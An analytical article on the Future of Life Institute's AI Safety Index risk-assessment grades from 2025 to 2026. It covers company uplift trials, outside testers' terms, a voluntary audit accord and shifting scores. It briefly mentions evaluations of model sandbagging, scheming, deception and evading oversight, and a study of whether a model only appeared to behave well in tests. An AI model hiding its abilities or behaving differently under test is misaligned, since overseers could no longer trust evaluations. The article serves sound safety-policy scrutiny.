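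So the trial gives little support for a large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few finishers, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Elicitation was a weakness here too. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues therefore warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.)

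The two results are compatible because one measures the quality of a written plan and the other measures success in the laboratory. AI may well help novices much more with planning than with laboratory work. In July 2025, the panel's only evidence was about planning and came from one company.

### Outside tests and their terms

FLI's 2025 survey included six questions about outside testing before release. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI returned the survey, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. OpenAI had refused to share anything for the first edition, and its answers this time are the fullest account of what a company allowed its testers to do.

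OpenAI gave at least one outside group a helpful-only or base version of the model with no filters. (A base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.) The longest access lasted between two and three weeks. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still capped the number. OpenAI paid some testers and said that payment did not depend on what they found.

The terms on publication were stricter. Testers signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the period before release. OpenAI included agreed excerpts from their reports in its system card and had the final say over what went in. Once the model was public, testers could run new tests and publish the results freely. FLI's summary on the grading sheet didn't mention this, though the panel also received the full survey answers.

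Testers' freedom to publish later has some value, but by then the decision that the tests should inform has been made. A tester who found a serious danger before release could tell OpenAI but could not warn the public without the company's consent. The panel concluded that confidentiality agreements limited the assurance that outside testing gave at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The sheet's evidence for such agreements comes only from OpenAI, which had answered the question.

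Readers saw little of what the testers found. Anthropic's system card included a one-page summary written by Apollo Research. OpenAI's had less than a page on Apollo's work, plus three pages of results in an appendix. METR published its own report on o3. The government institutes tested both companies' models, but neither system card gave details of their work.

Zhipu AI ticked the box for having commissioned outside tests, but explained that it "intend[ed] to share" its model with organisations it preferred not to name. FLI recorded no outside tests for the company. This was stricter than in 2024, when naming one firm in a survey answer was enough for an entry. The stricter approach seems right, because Zhipu's explanation described only a plan to share the model.

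xAI answered that it had commissioned none. It now had four people working on safety, having had no safety team in late 2024, but it set no formal risk management requirements for models used widely inside the company. Neither xAI nor OpenAI had a written policy of notifying an outside authority if tests showed an unacceptable risk. Zhipu AI said that its policy required it to tell a regulator.

### Nobody had an independent review

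An independent review is meant to check the company's own experiments, which outside testing does not do. For Anthropic's bioweapons trial, a reviewer might have asked to see the individual scores, checked how Deloitte graded the plans, and questioned whether 2.8 was a sensible threshold.

FLI entered "None" for all seven companies on the new indicator, so it could not help the panel rank them, even though FLI says it chooses indicators that reveal differences between companies. The indicator could still lower every company's grade. The case for including it is strong, because FLI said it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

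Anthropic came closest to meeting the independent-review test. It gave its outside testing partners its complete assessment of biological and related risks, including sensitive results that it did not publish. It also promised the British and American institutes a minimally redacted copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities. But sharing these documents did not amount to commissioning a review of them, and the sheet lists no published verdict from any of these experts.

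On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes outside audits. Elon Musk of xAI signed for SpaceX, so the accord covers every company in the July 2025 edition except the two Chinese ones. The companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026.

It is unclear how far the auditors will examine the tests themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord requires each company to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The auditor is to assess whether those controls work, which could include reviewing dangerous capability evaluations, since they are a main way to monitor capabilities. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary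 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a different question, because a model can work as intended and still help someone make a weapon. The White House was vaguer in December, saying only that the auditor would "monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

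An auditor who checks that a company ran its planned tests would satisfy part of FLI's indicator. The harder part is judging whether the tests were good enough and whether the company interpreted the results correctly. FLI also asks whether reviewers can publish their findings in full. According to Mascellino, reviewers under the accord report to a committee of the company's own board.

The companies don't have to go further. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Tegmark had said in the Future of Life Institute's press release for the July 2025 edition that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and had called for binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

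### "Very low confidence"

The reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest score of any company also made the harshest comment on risk assessment in July 2025. She had "very low confidence" that the companies' tests would catch a dangerous capability before it did serious damage. She wrote that companies usually failed to explain how a particular test related to a particular risk, and that they invested too little in outside evaluations.

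Biology quizzes illustrate her complaint about the tests. Failing an easy quiz is some evidence that a model cannot guide a novice through the much harder work of making a weapon, but passing one reveals little about how dangerous the model is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores, well above those of human experts, on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests, so such tests can no longer rule out much risk.

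The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, which had described the threat it was testing for and published thresholds for its bioweapons trial. But the company kept some thresholds secret and wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. In the later laboratory trial, models that had beaten experts on biology benchmarks gave novices at most modest help, which suggests that tests weakly linked to real risk can cause false alarms as well as missed dangers.

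On the July scale, a C means moderate confidence and a D means low confidence, so her words fit poorly with Anthropic's C+. Her own grade is confidential. If four reviewers graded the domain and she gave Anthropic a D, three Bs from the others would bring the average to 2.5. Two grades of C+ and two of B- would give the same average. In the first case, three reviewers would have high confidence in Anthropic's tests and one would have low confidence, while in the second, all four would be close to moderate. The same score can therefore reflect very different findings about whether anyone would notice a dangerous model in time.

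She may instead have graded Anthropic generously because it did more than its rivals, even though FLI told reviewers to use a fixed standard. Her grade would then reflect Anthropic's effort more than her confidence. FLI repeated her comment in the report's conclusions, but without her grade, readers cannot tell whether the C+ already accounts for her doubts.

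## December 2025: higher scores for every company graded before

All seven returning companies scored higher in Risk Assessment in the third edition than in July 2025, by 0.84 points on average. Meta's score rose least, by 0.18 points, and its grade stayed at D. Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, joined as the eighth company. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's December grading sheet, which covers evidence up to 8 November 2025.

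| Company and model | Change in score since July | Dangers tested | Outside testers before release | Bounty for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.68 | Biology, hacking, AI research, scheming | UK government institute, Apollo Research | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | +0.80 | Biology, hacking, AI research, deception | Nine named groups | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.88 | Biology, chemistry, nuclear and radiological weapons, hacking, AI research, scheming | Yes, but not named | No |
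| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | +1.15 | None reported | One named group | No |
| xAI, Grok 4 | +1.18 | Biology, chemistry, hacking, deception | Yes, but not named | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | +0.18 | Biology, chemistry, hacking (no results) | None reported | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | +1.00 | None reported | None reported | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | New | None reported | None reported | No |

The rise in grades is surprising because FLI found no evidence for any company on two of the six indicators. It found no human uplift trial, although Anthropic had one in July, and still no independent review of any company's own tests.

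### What the companies had done

The panel credited OpenAI with covering the widest range of risks. Besides testing for biology and hacking risks, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 could speed up AI research, for instance by replicating machine learning papers. It also looked at sandbagging, when a model hides an ability by doing badly on purpose. Nine outside groups tested GPT-5 before its release, up from five for o3, and Microsoft's team examined psychosocial harms. But OpenAI was already using the model widely inside the company before these groups finished, so their work could inform the public release but not the decision to use GPT-5 internally.

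Anthropic had the only bounty on the sheet that paid for jailbreaks. It offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats, compared with $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. This round targeted the safeguards on live systems, whereas earlier rounds had tested safeguards before release. Anthropic also studied the internal workings of Sonnet 4.5 to see whether the model behaved well or only appeared to in tests. FLI called this the first public effort of its kind on a frontier model.

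Anthropic's score rose by 0.68 even though its biology testing shrank. The July sheet lists ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and the December sheet lists six for Sonnet 4.5, all carried over from July. The four dropped were the uplift trial, two rounds of expert red-teaming and a set of knowledge questions, so Anthropic lost most of its biology evidence from human experts and trial participants.

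xAI published its first safety results. Its model card for Grok 4, dated 20 August 2025, reports tests of weapons-related knowledge, hacking, deception and persuasion. FLI drew on only three pages of it and found no tests of AI research and no account of elicitation. xAI also told FLI that outsiders had spent more than five weeks with a helpful-only or base version of the model. That was the longest access on the sheet, but xAI did not name the testers, so nobody can ask them what they found.

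Z.ai gave its testers similarly deep access and said they could publish without its approval once the model was released. The panel praised it as the only company to allow publication without censorship. OpenAI still allowed this only for tests run on the released model. Z.ai named only one tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under a Chinese ministry, which looked at "general safety issues". The sheet lists no published findings, so it is unclear whether any tester has published without approval.

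Meta still gave no results for its tests of Llama 4 and almost no detail on methods. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had nothing under any of the six indicators, and FLI advised both to start publishing "basic model evaluations". Each scored 1.00, a D, although the December definition of an F is "no credible assessment". Meta and xAI each scored only 0.18 more, even though xAI had published tests for the first time.

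### New disclosures

Five of the eight companies answered FLI's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so for the first time. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not reply.

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company gaining from disclosure. The panel assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro in both 2025 editions, but in July FLI had found nothing on elicitation and no details about the outside testers. Google has since published a fuller technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models. Readers could now use this report, other documents and the survey to judge how hard the testers had tried. FLI learned from the documents that Gemini had between 10 and 50 attempts at hacking challenges, and that Google compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours in tests of AI research. According to the survey, outside testers could work for three to five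 weeks with the safety filters off.

Some of this information was not new. The July sheet already linked to Google DeepMind's paper on whether its models could evade oversight, and the December sheet included details of elicitation from the same paper. FLI's closer reading may therefore account for part of the gain.

DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 1.00, but new disclosures cannot explain the increase. The model was the same, DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and its column contained no more information than before. FLI noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had helped to set standards, though neither of these is a test of R1.

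### New reviewers and new definitions

Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined the panel in December and could have raised the averages if they graded more generously than the other reviewers. FLI does not say whether either of them graded this domain, but the scores limit how large their effect could have been. The December averages are consistent with four, five, six or eight reviewers.

If there were four reviewers, and two repeated the July average for Anthropic of 2.5, the two new reviewers would each have had to give Anthropic about 3.85, close to an A, to bring the average to 3.18. An A requires independent review, which Anthropic did not have. With six or eight reviewers, even an A+ from both new reviewers would not have been enough. In the group of four, both new reviewers would have had to give DeepSeek a C even though its column was empty.

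So the newcomers probably do not explain the whole rise. This inference is uncertain because some of the six July panellists may have graded Risk Assessment in only one of the two editions.

Scores in the other domains are also evidence against the panel having graded more leniently overall. Among the seven returning companies, average scores fell by 0.35 in Current Harms and barely changed in Governance & Accountability. They rose by 0.20 in Existential Safety, 0.25 in Information Sharing and 0.51 in Safety Frameworks. Risk Assessment scores rose most, which suggests a cause specific to that domain.

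One possible explanation for the higher grades is the new grading scale, which gave more weight to the quality of the tests and less to confidence that they would detect a danger in time. A reviewer who thought Google DeepMind's tests were well made but doubted they would detect a danger in time would have had reason to give the company a C in July and perhaps a B in December.

FLI also loosened the criteria for two indicators, which gave companies more to report for the same practices. In July, the bug bounty indicator excluded programmes for ordinary security flaws. In December, FLI described those programmes too, so xAI's entry went from "None" to a long account of a bounty that excludes model behaviour. The July definition of outside testing also excluded collaborative arrangements, while in December FLI asked how independent the testers were.

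The grading sheets show that new disclosures did not cause DeepSeek's rise. For Google DeepMind, both the company's disclosures and the grading scale changed, so the sheets don't show how much each contributed. FLI could narrow down the causes by publishing the average change among reviewers who graded the domain in both editions, without revealing individual grades.

### Western habits and Chinese rules

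In July, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. The index rewards companies for regulating themselves and publishing what they do, and both are less common in China, where the state already regulates generative AI. A Chinese company might do safety work for a regulator and publish little of it. FLI added that language barriers could have affected its reading of Chinese sources.

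For December, FLI gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules in each domain, covering binding laws, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. The July sheet had contained only a short note on the government-supervised security assessment that public AI services in China must pass. The panel also gained a member based in China when Zeng joined.

The summary gave reviewers little reason to raise grades in Risk Assessment. FLI found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it does not specify which risks to assess and does not apply to the three Chinese companies' models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication as possible dangers, but requires testing only for whether a model can help with cyberattacks.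 National guidance recommends regular testing for loss of control but is not legally binding.

This weakens the charge of bias in this domain. Because Chinese law doesn't require tests for biological weapons, reviewers have less reason to assume that a company with an empty column ran them privately for the government. China does have a binding national standard for watermarking, which belongs to another domain, and the panel gave Chinese companies credit for following it.

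The new context may still have helped DeepSeek. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta had a new model or answered the survey, and both faced the same new reviewers and scale, yet DeepSeek gained 1.00 points and Meta 0.18. Reviewers may have credited DeepSeek for working under Chinese regulation, especially since the new scale mentions controlling harm. But DeepSeek started from zero, where moving from an F to the next grade is worth 0.7 points, so a slightly more lenient panel would have raised its score much more than Meta's.

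### What the panel still found missing

The panel thought companies assessed too narrow a range of risks. One reviewer pointed out that none of them considered environmental harm, despite controversy over data centres polluting water. None of the six indicators covers environmental harm, so this criticism does little to distinguish between companies. No company had published an estimate of the probability that the superintelligence it hopes to build will escape control.

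The panel also doubted the validity of the tests, meaning how well their results predict what would happen in the real world. Even in biology, the area they have studied most, companies relied on separate tasks. They did little to uncover knowledge that a model has but does not show, or to test models under attack and in realistic use. This complaint fits poorly with the Bs the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI, since the December definition of a B requires "good validity".

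Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all restricted what outside testers could publish before release. Anthropic and xAI let them publish after a company review that could include redactions. Google DeepMind paid its testers, which the panel treated as a threat to the testers' independence.

Google DeepMind's control over the results matters more than its payments to the testers. It chose the testers, did not name them, collected their raw data, and had its own staff rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. An outsider could not tell whether those reports matched what the testers had found. Payment alone seems a weak objection, because companies in many industries pay their auditors and testers need money to do thorough work.

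News coverage stressed how low the grades were. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few were above a C, and The Independent wrote that most AI companies were failing to manage catastrophic risks.

### July 2026: did the rise last?

The fourth edition added a ninth company, France's Mistral. Anthropic again came first overall with a C+, and its score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report gives letters but no scores for Risk Assessment. The last column of the table shows the range each letter implies if FLI still rounded down.

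| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 3.00 | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) |
| Anthropic | 2.5 | 3.18 | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.8 | 2.68 | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) |
| Meta | 1.0 | 1.18 | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) |
| xAI | 0 | 1.18 | D- (0.7 to 1.0) |
| Z.ai | 0.35 | 1.50 | F (below 0.7) |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1.00 | F (below 0.7) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not in the index | 1.00 | F (below 0.7) |
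| Mistral | not in the index | not in the index | F (below 0.7) |

Most of the rise did not last. Anthropic lost about half a point or more and returned to roughly its July 2025 level. OpenAI lost at least 0.3 points but stayed slightly above its earlier score and now led the domain. Google DeepMind kept at least half a point of its gain. Z.ai fell by at least 0.8 points.

These results also help test the explanations for December's higher grades. Li and Zeng were still on the panel, and FLI again gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, but this wasn't enough to keep the three Chinese companies from falling from a D to an F. Google DeepMind and xAI, which had published more about their tests in 2025, kept part of their gains, while DeepSeek, which had published nothing new, lost some or all of its gain. Z.ai answered the survey again but still fell to an F, perhaps because its December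 gain had been based on survey answers rather than published tests.

Anthropic's fall is harder to explain. Its biology evidence for Claude Opus 4.7 included red-teaming by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, which the December evidence for Sonnet 4.5 had lacked. One reviewer criticised Anthropic's "minimal external footprint" and the absence of an independent audit, but it had no independent audit in December either. FLI had given reviewers a summary of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Reviewers may therefore have expected more in 2026, and seen disclosures they would have considered generous in 2025 as the legal minimum.

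FLI again reported that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. But FLI's own sheet includes preliminary results from a laboratory uplift trial in Google DeepMind's biology evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial. FLI may have excluded it because it used another model.

Meta is the only company whose score certainly rose. It answered the full survey for the first time, and its bug bounties now covered catastrophic risks. The panel also found that Meta had run more internal and external tests on its new model, Muse Spark, though none for manipulation. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment, including a lack of data on AI research.
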